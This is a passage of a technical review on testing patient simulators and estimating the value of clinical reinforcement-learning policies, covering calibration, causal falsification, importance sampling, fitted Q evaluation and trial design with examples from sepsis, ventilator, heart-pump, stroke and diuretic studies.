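In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a simulator of patients on ventilators with real records. To predict the next hour, the simulator finds the 100 most similar recorded situations, keeps those in which doctors chose the same ventilator settings, and uses the changes that followed. Under the clinicians' policy, the MMD between simulated and real patient courses was 0.228. It was 0.236 for Health Gym and 0.688 for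 ehrMGAN, two existing generators of artificial patient records.

Health Gym's score was almost as good, yet the ages of its patients went up and down during a stay. Chang and Kuo therefore also compared single transitions. Their method was the most accurate of those they tried for combinations of situation and settings that appear in the training data, but a recurrent neural network was slightly better for unseen combinations. The test of whole courses is less demanding than it looks. All courses started from training patients, and all had 20 steps, so the test could not have detected early endings.

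Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison by training a classifier to distinguish their simulator's rollouts from compressed descriptions of real patients' courses. Shuffling the time steps made the two easier to tell apart, which suggests that the rollouts reproduce some of the real sequence of events. But they caution that agreement between compressed descriptions doesn't show that the rollouts match the clinical measurements, which the compression may have left out.

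### Comparing the chance of ending at each step

For each time step, researchers enter the recorded states and treatments of the held-out patients still in intensive care into the simulator. They then compare the average predicted chances of death and live discharge with the shares of patients who died and who were discharged alive. With 300 patients and a true chance of 7 per cent, the observed share will usually fall within about 3 percentage points of the true chance, so small gaps between prediction and observation could be due to chance.

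If the predicted termination probabilities are too high before the time limit and far too low at the limit, censoring is the likely cause, as in the rebuilt AI Clinician. Repeating the comparison on training patients helps distinguish an overfitted termination model from one that fails only in unfamiliar states.

Predictions can also be accurate on average but too extreme in both directions. The calibration slope detects this by relating actual outcomes to the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 on new patients is a common sign of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, patients with a predicted chance of 90 per cent would have an actual chance of 75 per cent, and those with a predicted chance of 10 per cent would have an actual chance of 25 per cent.

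Li and colleagues checked 24 combinations of outcome and time horizon. After they adjusted the predictions using data from separate patients, the median slope was 0.988, and 17 of the 24 slopes were between 0.9 and 1.1. The adjustment also corrected overconfidence in the predictions of the measurements. Ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the values 72 hours later contained only 65.5 per cent before the adjustment and 81.4 per cent after it.

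Adjusting a simulator's predictions for the error found by comparing them with patient records is valid for patients treated as the recorded ones were. A new policy may choose treatments for which the error is much larger, so researchers need to repeat the comparison for each treatment that has enough records.

### Changing only the treatment

For this test, researchers keep a patient's recorded state fixed, change only the dose, and compare the simulator's predictions. A vasopressor should raise blood pressure, and a larger dose should usually raise it more. The rise should appear within the first four-hour step. In one of the surgical patient's rollouts, it appeared a step later.

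A weak response isn't always an error, because some treatments do little for some patients, as Nam and colleagues note about their own sensitivity measure. Gaggar and colleagues add that it is still an open question how a model's sensitivity to actions relates to its usefulness for planning.

A simple version of the test replaces each patient's recorded doses with another patient's. If the forecasts get no worse, the simulator is not using the doses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a similar check before planning with *PulmoWorld*, a pneumonia simulator. Their program may compare treatments only if knowing the actual treatment improves the forecast and there is enough supporting data. They also require the predicted effects to be accurate, but could check this only in five artificial environments where they knew the true mechanism.

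A confounded simulator can easily pass the shuffling test. In the earlier invented example, where a helpful drug looked deadly, shuffling the treatments would make the forecasts much worse, because treatment is a sign of severe illness. Fan and colleagues list other reasons why simulated responses may differ from true effects, including incomplete records of what doctors did.

### What the records can disprove

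No amount of hospital data can prove that a simulator responds correctly to treatment without further assumptions, because the records never show what would have happened to the same patients under another treatment (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, 2023). Researchers usually assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, but this is rarely true in a hospital. Cornish and colleagues therefore look for predictions that must be wrong whatever the records omit.

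In the invented example, 280 of 1,000 patients received the drug and 76 of them died. Nobody knows how many of the other 720 would have died on it, so mortality if everyone received the drug could be anywhere from 7.6 per cent (if none of the 720 died) to 79.6 per cent (if all of them did). A simulator that predicts a figure outside this range is wrong, even if the data are confounded.

The method is reliable but often inconclusive. The true figure in the example is 11.2 per cent, but the confounded prediction of 27.1 per cent also lies within the limits. Any simulator that reproduces the recorded average for the treated patients will pass, because that average always lies between the limits. The limits are also wider for rarer treatments. Six of 632 patients received the treatment recommended for the surgical patient, and all six survived, so the limits on its survival rate are 0.9 and 100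 per cent.

Cornish and colleagues extended the method to sequences of treatments and to groups of patients whose measurements follow a similar course, which can narrow the limits. They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology, on the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They used 583 of these patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses and the rest to test them. Each hypothesis was that Pulse's average for one measurement after a given sequence of doses fell on the correct side of one limit.

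The tests rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about Pulse's predictions of blood chloride, 21 of 94 about sodium and 2 of 154 about systolic blood pressure. Pulse's sodium predictions were consistently too high and its chloride predictions too low. The few rejections for blood pressure don't show that Pulse predicts it well, since the limits used in the tests may have been too wide to detect errors.

Comparing Pulse's predictions directly with the recorded averages could have been misleading. For example, Pulse predicted bicarbonate, another blood measurement, for two groups of patients. Its predictions were closer to the recorded averages in one group, but the test proved Pulse wrong for that group. In the other group, Pulse could still have been right despite the larger gap, because the recorded patients may have differed from those whose doctors chose other doses.

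Li and colleagues tested a different weakness by comparing patients in the same current state but with different histories. They matched 404 pairs of patients who had just begun a period of single-organ support and had been in intensive care for the same length of time. One patient in each pair had previously needed no support, and the other had needed support for two organs. Those who had previously needed no support were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be off support within 24 hours, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 12.9.

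Their neural network predicted a difference of 6.4 points. Two counting models that used only the current support and elapsed time predicted no difference. Such a failure suggests that the state is missing information.

### Comparing one step with many

The next test measures prediction error in two ways on the same held-out patients. The first gives the simulator the true state before every prediction. The second has it continue from its own predictions, as it must during policy training. If the one-step error from the first measurement is much larger for held-out patients than for training patients, the simulator has overfitted. If that error is small for both groups but long rollouts diverge from the records, errors are accumulating.

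The simulator that is most accurate one step ahead may not be the most accurate several steps ahead. Tang and colleagues compared PulmoWorld with two standard neural networks on 300 pneumonia patients. One network had a lower error than PulmoWorld at the first step, and the other had a lower error than PulmoWorld at the second. By the fourth step, PulmoWorld was slightly better than both, with an error of 0.578 compared with 0.593 and 0.595.

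A simulator can predict outcomes accurately from real patient histories and still produce unrealistic rollouts. Li and colleagues' simulator predicted death in hospital from real histories with a score of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance. In 14-day rollouts, it started breathing support in about 50% more patients than doctors had.

Many simulators are random, so a single rollout can differ from the real course without being wrong. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes this into account:

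$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb E|x-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|x-x'|$$

Here $y$ is the recorded value, and $x$ and $x'$ are two independent simulated values. Lower scores are better. Suppose the recorded blood pressure is 70. A simulator that always predicts 65 scores 5, while one that predicts 60 or 70 with equal probability scores 2.5, because it gave the correct value some probability.

### Validating the heart-pump simulator

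Tumay and colleagues used this score to test the heart-pump simulator in which they evaluated CORMPO. They split their patients into 65 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing, and compared their model with four alternatives:

| | Their simulator | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all 12 measurements | 5.41 | 7.61 |
| Average error, pump level unchanged | 4.90 | 6.83 |
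| Average error, pump level changed | 7.47 | 10.06 |
| CRPS | 3.45 | 4.43 |
| Correct direction of blood pressure | 88% | 89% |

The simulator's error was 52 per cent larger when the pump level changed, and these cases matter most for a policy that changes the level. The simulator may have learned too little about the pump's effect, or these patients may have been harder to predict because doctors adjust the pump when a patient's condition is changing. The models scored almost the same on the test of direction. If blood pressure was flat most of the time, a model that always predicted no change would also do well on this test.

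The simulator's errors in the measurements used to calculate the reward grew more slowly than linearly over six hours. But when Tumay and colleagues ran the clinicians' own pump settings through the simulator, the physiological reward was mostly higher than in the real patients' records. The gap widened over longer periods and reached 60 per cent. They consider this tolerable, but it is much larger than the 23 per cent by which CORMPO outscored the clinicians in the same simulator. Some of the excess may raise both policies' scores equally and so cancel out when they are compared.

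The excess probably arises because the reward depends on the lowest blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility in each hour. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to smooth out brief dips, so its simulated patients would lose fewer points. If so, the excess would reflect a specification error rather than overfitting.

### Refitting on other patients

To test for overfitting directly, researchers draw a new sample of patients from the training data, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. They refit the simulator, retrain the policy and count the states in which its recommendation changes. They also need to retrain on the original patients with different random seeds. If this changes the policy just as much, the cause is unstable training rather than the choice of patients.

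Resampling would only partly reveal the problem with the surgical patient's recommendation. In about 29 per cent of resamples, the recommended treatment would have fewer than five of its original six observations, so it would fall below the AI Clinician's cut-off and disappear. In the rest, every patient who received it would still survive, because the records contain no deaths among them. Splitting the patients into two halves is a stricter test, since each half would contain only about three of the six observations.

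Chang and Kuo made a related comparison using patients from other hospitals. They trained seven algorithms on MIMIC-IV patients left out of their simulator, and again on 3,877 stays from eICU, a database covering more than 200 hospitals. They ran all the resulting policies in the same simulator. The results for the most severely ill simulated patients include:

| | Trained on MIMIC-IV | Trained on eICU |
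|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic: unprecedented settings | 6% | 69% |
| Soft actor-critic: met criteria for removing the ventilator | 94% | 7% |
| Other six algorithms: unprecedented settings | 5–8% | 6–8% |

The policy's chosen settings are "unprecedented" if none of the 100 most similar recorded situations included them. The hospitals used different ventilator settings, so the data differed by more than chance. But six algorithms handled the change, which suggests that the problem was mainly how soft actor-critic learned from the new data. The simulator stayed the same, so this comparison doesn't show whether it had overfitted.

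A recommendation that survives refitting can still be wrong, because errors from confounding and censoring are stable across samples.

### Counting the recommended treatments

For every state, researchers count how often clinicians gave the treatment that the policy recommends. Low counts suggest that the policy relies on a few lucky outcomes. Researchers also compare how often the policy and the clinicians choose each treatment for the same patients. If the policy mostly chooses one treatment, the simulator's predictions may barely change with treatment, or the reward may favour that option.

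Chang and Kuo's simulator counts matching records and stops a rollout when the policy chooses settings that have none. The clinicians' policy triggered this for no more than 3 per cent of patients, so false alarms seem uncommon. However, a single matching record is enough to pass, as with the eligible-actions rule. The dataset has only 368,169 recorded examples for an estimated 50 trillion possible situations, so even the nearest matches may not be very similar. Chang and Kuo acknowledge that the check may reject treatments that are rare but valid.

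Comparing policies by the number of different treatments they use can be misleading when stays differ in length. For the most severely ill patients, the clinicians' policy used 55 combinations of settings, and double DQN, one of the learned policies, used 14. But simulated stays averaged 95 hours under the clinicians' policy and 15 under double DQN, so double DQN had far fewer hours in which to vary treatment. Comparing the share of hours spent on each setting avoids this problem.

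### Inspecting individual patient courses

The tests so far look for faults that researchers already expect. Trajectory inspection, the method Ji and colleagues used on the rebuilt AI Clinician, can reveal others:

1. To find surprising treatments, list the states in which clinicians chose the policy's recommendation at most 1 per cent of the time. Ji and colleagues found 15. Pick one where the recommended dose is much higher than usual, and start rollouts where a real patient reached that state and received the most common treatment.
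2. To find surprising outcomes, run five rollouts from the start of each test patient's course. Subtract the real reward from the average simulated one, average the differences for patients with the same starting state, and pick a state with a large gap.
3. Plot the real and simulated courses together, including vital signs, laboratory values and doses. Have a clinician read them alongside the patient's full medical notes.
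4. Turn anything implausible into a question about the whole dataset, and check how common it is.

The rule for surprising outcomes will select some patients who were simply unlucky, even if the simulator is accurate. Suppose only one test patient starts in a state with a true survival rate of 80 per cent, and that patient dies. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, an accurate simulator would predict +60 on average, so the gap would be 160 points out of a possible 200. Adding some randomly chosen patients would show the reviewer what ordinary rollouts look like.

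The measurements plotted from a counting simulator are typical values for a group of patients, so small differences between a simulated value and the patient's own measurement have little meaning. Ji and colleagues therefore also plotted the group values for the real course, so that a clinician could compare group values in both.

A clinician can judge whether a drug works at the right speed, whether the steps of care come in a sensible order, and whether the state leaves out something important in the notes, such as the second patient's cancer. But a clinician can't tell from reading a few courses whether a predicted survival rate of 90 per cent should be 85, or whether an unusual dose would have helped a patient who never received it. Clinicians may also reject a good treatment because it is unfamiliar, or be influenced by knowing what happened to the patient.

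The ventilator policies would be worth inspecting. For the most severely ill patients, double DQN met the criteria for removing the ventilator in 95 per cent of cases, after about 16 hours on average, compared with 39 per cent and about 55 hours for the clinicians' policy. One of the criteria is a low oxygen concentration, which the policy controls. Lowering it immediately brings the patient closer to meeting them, provided the simulator predicts that she will tolerate it. The simulator learned to predict this from patients whose doctors may have lowered the oxygen because the patients were already recovering. In Chang and Kuo's published example, blood oxygen does fall at first, so the simulator captures at least some of the risk. A clinician could check whether the patients who recover fastest were ready to breathe with less support.

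### Symptoms and likely causes

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table gives the most likely ones to check first.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay is right, but many stays are very short | Replay clinicians' policy; compare endings by step | Censoring, or no elapsed time in the state |
| Endings are accurate for training patients but not new ones | Compare endings by step | Overfitted termination model |
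| Endings are accurate for new patients, but rollouts end early | Compare recorded and simulated states | Unfamiliar states or treatments |
| Dose hardly affects the prediction | Change or shuffle treatments | Too little variation in treatment, or a badly specified model |
| A helpful drug looks harmful, even after refitting | Change only the treatment; refit | Confounding |
| One-step error is small, but long rollouts drift | Compare one step with many | Accumulating errors |
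| Recommendations change with the sample of patients | Refit on resampled patients | Overfitting, if changing the seed has less effect |
| Recommended doses are rare in the records | Count treatments by state | Lucky outcomes in small samples |
| Nearly everyone gets the same treatment | Compare treatment frequencies | Weak response to treatment, or the reward |
| Patients leave while still on a vasopressor | Inspect individual courses | Coarse time steps, or a policy that overuses the drug |

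## Estimating what a policy is worth before any patient is treated

A simulator can pass every check on recorded patients and still overestimate the value of a new policy, because the policy may choose treatments that the checks barely covered. Researchers therefore need to estimate separately how patients would fare under the policy, which is called off-policy evaluation.

The easiest estimate to get is the policy's score in the simulator used to train it, but this is circular. Training selected the policy because it scored well there, so any simulator error that helped the policy get selected also raises the estimate.

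### Scoring in a second simulator

Researchers can fit a second simulator and score the finished policy there. How much this helps depends on how many errors the two simulators share. If their errors are similar in size and have a correlation of $\rho$, then on average

$$\text{overestimate in the second}\approx\rho\times\text{overestimate in the first}$$

At a correlation of 0.7, a policy that looks 10 points too good in the first simulator will still look about 7 points too good in the second.

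Two simulators fitted to the same patients share those patients' lucky outcomes, so fitting the second simulator to different patients lowers the correlation. The policy that Böck and colleagues trained scored much lower in a second simulator built from other patients. But two groups of patients from the same hospital still share its confounding, censoring and missing variables.

The heart-pump studies of CORMPO and GORMPO both scored their policies in a second simulator fitted to the same patients, and the GORMPO study also used that simulator to tune its penalty.

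Tumay and colleagues give two reasons for scoring policies this way. Doctors can look at simulated patient courses and see what might follow from each pump level, whereas importance sampling, the usual alternative, gives only a score. Importance sampling is also unreliable here because the data include too few unstable patients at low pump levels. That objection is fair, but the same shortage means that the simulator's predictions for those patients are guesses.

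The team plans to try combining the two approaches and to have intensive-care doctors review the clinical measures, which the researchers designed themselves. In the GORMPO study, Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that testing in a simulator limits what they can conclude about safety in real patients.

### Reweighting real patients

Importance sampling gives patient $i$ in the records the weight

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

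where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. A patient gets a large weight if her doctors made choices that the policy favours but doctors rarely make. She has to stand in for all the similar patients who were treated differently. Weighted importance sampling then averages the returns $G_i$:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In an invented example, 1,000 patients each need three treatment decisions, and the policy always recommends one specific treatment. The estimate uses only patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendation at all three decisions.

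| Group | Patients | Chance that doctors agree with the policy at each step | Patients who match at all three steps | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 80% | 307 | 1.95 | 31.6% |
| B | 300 | 30% | 8 | 37 | 15.6% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 52.7% |

The one patient in group C carries more than half of the weight. Suppose 276 of the 307 matching patients in group A survive, and 6 of the 8 in group B. The policy's estimated survival rate is then 92.9 per cent if she survives and 40.2 per cent if she dies.

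The effective sample size measures this problem:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same. Here it is 3.6, although 316 patients have a weight above zero.

A larger effective sample size doesn't always mean a more reliable estimate. There is only about a 10 per cent chance that anyone in group C matches the policy. If nobody does, the estimated survival rate is 85.0 per cent and the effective sample size rises to 66, but the estimate contains no information about group C. That group is a tenth of the patients, and they may be the ones the policy would harm.

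Long stays make matches much rarer. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 13 steps, only two or three of 20,000 patients will match it throughout.

The weights also depend on probabilities that researchers have to estimate. If doctors agreed with the policy 20 per cent of the time in group C instead of 10, the correct weight would be 125 instead of 1,000. In *Position*, a critical review of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates tended to be worst where the probabilities were small, which is where the weights are largest. When they tried calibration, a standard adjustment meant to make predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, more of the probabilities moved towards 0 and 1, and the largest weights grew.

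Researchers can check the weights by comparing patients who received different treatments, who should be alike in age, blood pressure and other measurements after correct weighting. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual sepsis data and its 25 actions. They conclude that either existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for long treatment sequences. The variances they compared had diverged by the fourth step, and a record can have 18 steps. When they considered only fluids, which leaves five actions, the variances had diverged by the fifth step.

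### Predicting returns instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids these weights. It trains a model to predict the return that would follow each treatment if the policy made all the later decisions. The program starts with a rough model $Q_0$ and repeatedly fits a new one to the targets

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_k(s'_i,a')$$

where $r_i$ is the recorded reward and $s'_i$ the recorded next state. Each round carries information about outcomes back by one more step. The equation used to train a policy takes the highest estimate at the next state, whereas this one averages over the treatments the policy would choose. It therefore doesn't pick out the luckiest estimate at every step.

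The method uses every recorded step, so its estimates usually vary less than those from importance sampling. But the model has to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave, and the method has no built-in warning like the effective sample size. If researchers fit the model to the same records that trained the policy, it can also repeat the policy's mistakes. In the surgical patient's case, it would learn from the same six survivors.

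Fitted Q evaluation is still much better than using the values that the policy's own network learned during training. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two in about 450 training runs on data from stroke patients. The training values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. Rhee also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q evaluation ranked policies in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the training values.

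Doubly robust estimates combine predictions with weights. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\bigl(G_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the predicted return under the policy and $\hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ the predicted return for the treatment the patient actually received. The weighted term corrects the prediction by the amount it missed for real patients. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right, which explains the name.

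A single patient can still dominate the estimate. Suppose the three decisions in the invented example are treated as one, and the model predicts 85 per cent survival overall and 80 per cent for the matching patient in group C. If the other corrections cancel out, her survival adds 20 points, giving an impossible estimate of 105 per cent, while her death subtracts 80 points, giving 5 per cent.

### When random treatment outscores doctors

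One way to test an evaluation method is to use it on policies nobody would want. Luo and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, covering ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. Some policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or giving everyone the maximum.

The table shows some of the results for one reward, which subtracts points at each step according to how ill the patient is, and one more point if the patient dies. Scores closer to zero are better. The doctors' score is the average return in the records.

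| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random doses outscored the doctors on both measures, and giving every patient the maximum dose outscored them on the doubly robust measure. The imitation policy is the most useful comparison, because a policy that copies doctors should score about as well as they do. Its weighted importance sampling estimate is close to the doctors' score, but its doubly robust estimate is about 4 points too high. The predictions behind the doubly robust estimate must have been badly wrong for this reward.

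Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies and an imitation policy in every study. If an evaluation method scores random treatment above doctors' treatment, researchers have little reason to trust it when it scores a learned policy highly.

Their results include weak evidence that learned policies can be useful. In one group of patients whose risk of death fell quickly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. The evidence is weak because random doses also outscored the doctors in that group, at −3.14.

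The researchers who developed SepsisAgent, the treatment adviser based on a language model, ran into a related problem. Before training their own system, they tested whether general-purpose language models give better advice when they can consult a learned simulator. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* reports these results for Gemini-3-Flash on 725 sepsis stays:

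| | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Followed guidelines | Underdosing | Overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 94.8% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 8.17 | 9.09 | 96.4% | 1.19% | 2.58% |
| With the simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 93.6% | 1.90% | 2.60% |
| With the simulator and guideline advice | 4.49 | 7.78 | 95.2% | 0.78% | 1.16% |

With the simulator, the doubly robust score fell by half, from well above the clinicians' score to below it, but the weighted importance sampling score rose. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the simulator helped.

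The paper concludes that language models may misread simulated responses and pursue short-term improvements that harm patients later. This is plausible, since the model followed guidelines less often and undertreated patients more often when it had the simulator. But errors in the estimates could also explain the opposing scores, and only the patients' real outcomes under each policy could show which explanation is right.

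There are other reasons to treat these scores with caution. Gemini-3-Flash, which had no training on these records, outscored the clinicians by more than 60 per cent on both measures while overdosing patients more than 13 times as often. A third measure, which applies importance weights separately at each step, gives the clinicians 10.82 instead of 5.27. Scoring the clinicians' own choices requires no reweighting, so the two importance sampling scores should be about the same. The methods may differ in how they treat stays that have already ended.

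### Gains that come from data processing

Researchers can measure the error in an estimate only where they can also run the policy. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, used an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. They recorded what happened as an expert program adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. They then averaged the records into two-hour or four-hour steps, much as sepsis researchers do, and trained policies on each version.

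For the policies trained on averaged records, fitted Q evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as those of the expert program. In the diabetes simulator, these policies did no better than the expert program, and some did worse. With the original irregular records, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

Averaging had changed the apparent effects of treatment. Short bursts of insulin became long, gentle increases that nobody had given. In one case, an insulin increase that followed a meal appeared to come before it. The evaluation used the same altered records as the training, so it contained the same mistakes. Adding more records processed the same way would not help, because the distortion is systematic.

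It is unclear how far this applies to sepsis simulators, because Frost and colleagues tested only methods that learn directly from records, with continuous insulin doses and few measurements per patient. They suggest that records with more measurements might be less sensitive to averaging.

### Gains that come from the reward

The stroke study shows how an apparent benefit can depend on how researchers define the reward. Rhee used records of 44,894 patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, once during acute care and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Importance sampling was impractical because the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent, equivalent to about 94 patients in the whole group.

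Rhee first used fitted Q evaluation with an ordinary reward. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available at the start, and rewarded only the difference between actual and predicted disability. One point on the disability scale corresponds to about 0.167 units of this reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
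| Disability after 3 months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Predicted disability removed | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Predictions removed from disability and deterioration | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability after 1 year | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| The same, with predicted disability removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

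The largest three-month gain had a p-value of 0.0002 but was only 0.06 points on the disability scale. Once Rhee removed the predictions, no gain was statistically significant. Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", because the reward partly measures how ill patients were before treatment.

A simple calculation suggests a more specific explanation. If $c$ is the average predicted part of the reward, subtracting it changes the comparison between the policy and the doctors to

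$$(V_{\text{policy}}-c)-(V_{\text{doctors}}-c)=V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{doctors}}$$

The prediction is fixed before treatment, so $c$ is the same for both and the true gain can't change. If the estimated gain does change, the evaluation model probably had not fully accounted for stroke severity. Retraining the policy with the new reward may also have contributed.

The three-month comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions, because Rhee removed the penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery from the reward along with them. The one-year rewards are easier to compare because they use only the disability scale for the final outcome, and in that comparison the gain disappeared completely.

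The E-value, a common check for confounding, measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which looks very robust. However, Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, so even a tiny benefit can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise.

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes fitted Q evaluation, an effective sample size of at least 10 per cent, and a test of whether the gain remains after severity is removed from the reward. The checklist comes from experience with one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

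### Repeated data splits

Researchers often train many candidate policies with different algorithms and settings, then keep the one with the highest score on a separate validation set. That score tends to overestimate the chosen policy's value, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, recommend splitting the data repeatedly:

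1. Divide the patients at random into two halves, one for training and one for validation.
2. Train every candidate on the training half and score it on the validation half.
3. Repeat this with new random splits and average each candidate's scores.
4. Retrain the candidate with the highest average on all the patients.

They tested this in an artificial sepsis environment where they could measure each policy's true return. With records of 1,000 simulated patients and up to 540 candidates to choose from, the results were:

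| Selection method | True return of the chosen policy |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | −1.92 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.74 |
| Two random splits | 2.40 |
| Five random splits | 6.75 |
| Best available candidate | 7.86 |

A single split did worst of all the methods compared. Five-fold cross-validation also tests each candidate five times, but each validation set contains only a fifth of the patients, which is too few for importance sampling. The advantage of repeated splits shrank as the number of patients rose to 5,000, as expected if repeated splits mainly reduce overfitting.

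Repeated splits, like refitting on resampled patients, can't correct confounding or censoring. As Nie and colleagues acknowledge, they also don't give an accurate estimate of the final policy's value, because the last step uses all the data for training. Researchers who need such an estimate have to keep a separate group of patients out of the whole process.

### A policy that mostly defers to doctors

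Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) did keep such a group in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Their method, PROP-RL, decides each day whether to give a patient a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. They developed the policy on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays at the same hospital in 2019.

PROP-RL uses ten random splits to choose its settings, including how it groups patients into states. It also lets doctors decide wherever the choice seems to make little difference. The final policy left the decision to doctors in 36 of its 60 states and recommended their usual choice in 22. It differed from their usual choice in the other two, where it always recommended the diuretic and doctors gave it about a third of the time.

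| Patients in the 2019 test | Estimated mortality, doctors | Estimated mortality, policy | 95% interval for the reduction | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.2% | 5.7% | −0.03 to 1.05 points | 3,168 |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 to 2.75 points | 550 |

These effective sample sizes are far larger than in most sepsis studies, mainly because the policy rarely disagrees with doctors. This agreement makes the estimate more precise but leaves the policy less room to improve on doctors' decisions.

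Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the rule for deferring to doctors, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 per cent in validation. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, but a low effective sample size only shows that the policies often disagreed with doctors. With the rule but only one split of the data and one way of grouping patients, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 per cent, higher than the doctors'. This is better evidence that the choice of patients affected the results.

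Two problems remain. Patients in the two states had slightly worse kidney function than average, and doctors may have withheld the drug for reasons that the records don't include. The study also cuts off each record after eight days and assigns the final reward there, although 24 per cent of stays lasted ten days or more. The transition model therefore contains artificial endings like those in the AI Clinician's data. These endings affect the policy's training more than its score, because importance sampling uses the patients' real outcomes.

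### Other hospitals, silent running and trials

Testing a policy on data from a later year can show whether it still looks good after patients and practice have changed. Data from another hospital also come from doctors with different habits. A recommendation based on a few patients who happened to do well should lose its apparent benefit there, but one based on confounding may keep it, because the same confounding is likely in that hospital's data too.

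Comparisons between hospitals can mislead too. In the stroke study, the policy seemed to offer the most improvement at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it most. The correlation between agreement and estimated gain was −0.495 before Rhee removed severity from the reward and −0.026 afterward.

The next step is silent running, in which the policy receives live patient data but doctors don't see its recommendations. A hospital can find out whether measurements arrive in time, how often the policy disagrees with doctors, and whether it recommends doses they consider dangerous. Silent running can also reveal timing problems like those in the diabetes study, since real decisions don't come at fixed intervals. It can't show whether the policy improves survival, because patients still get the treatment their doctors choose.

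Only a trial that randomly assigns some doctors or patients to receive the recommendations can test that directly. Frost and colleagues report that this field has few prospective studies, which follow patients treated after the policy is ready. The results for heart pumps, stroke, diuretics and SepsisAgent all come from past records or simulators. Lee and colleagues regard their estimate as a preliminary step in deciding which policies deserve a prospective study.

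Their results also show why a trial should focus on patients for whom the policy would change treatment. A trial with the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level would need about 70,000 hospital stays to detect a fall in mortality from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent. It would need about 3,600 to detect a fall from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent among patients who reach the two disputed states. The hospital had 2,152 such stays in 2019, so it could enrol enough patients in about 20 months.

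This assumes that the estimated benefit is real and that doctors follow the advice. If they followed it only half the time when it differed from their own plan, the benefit would be about half as large and the trial would need roughly four times as many patients.
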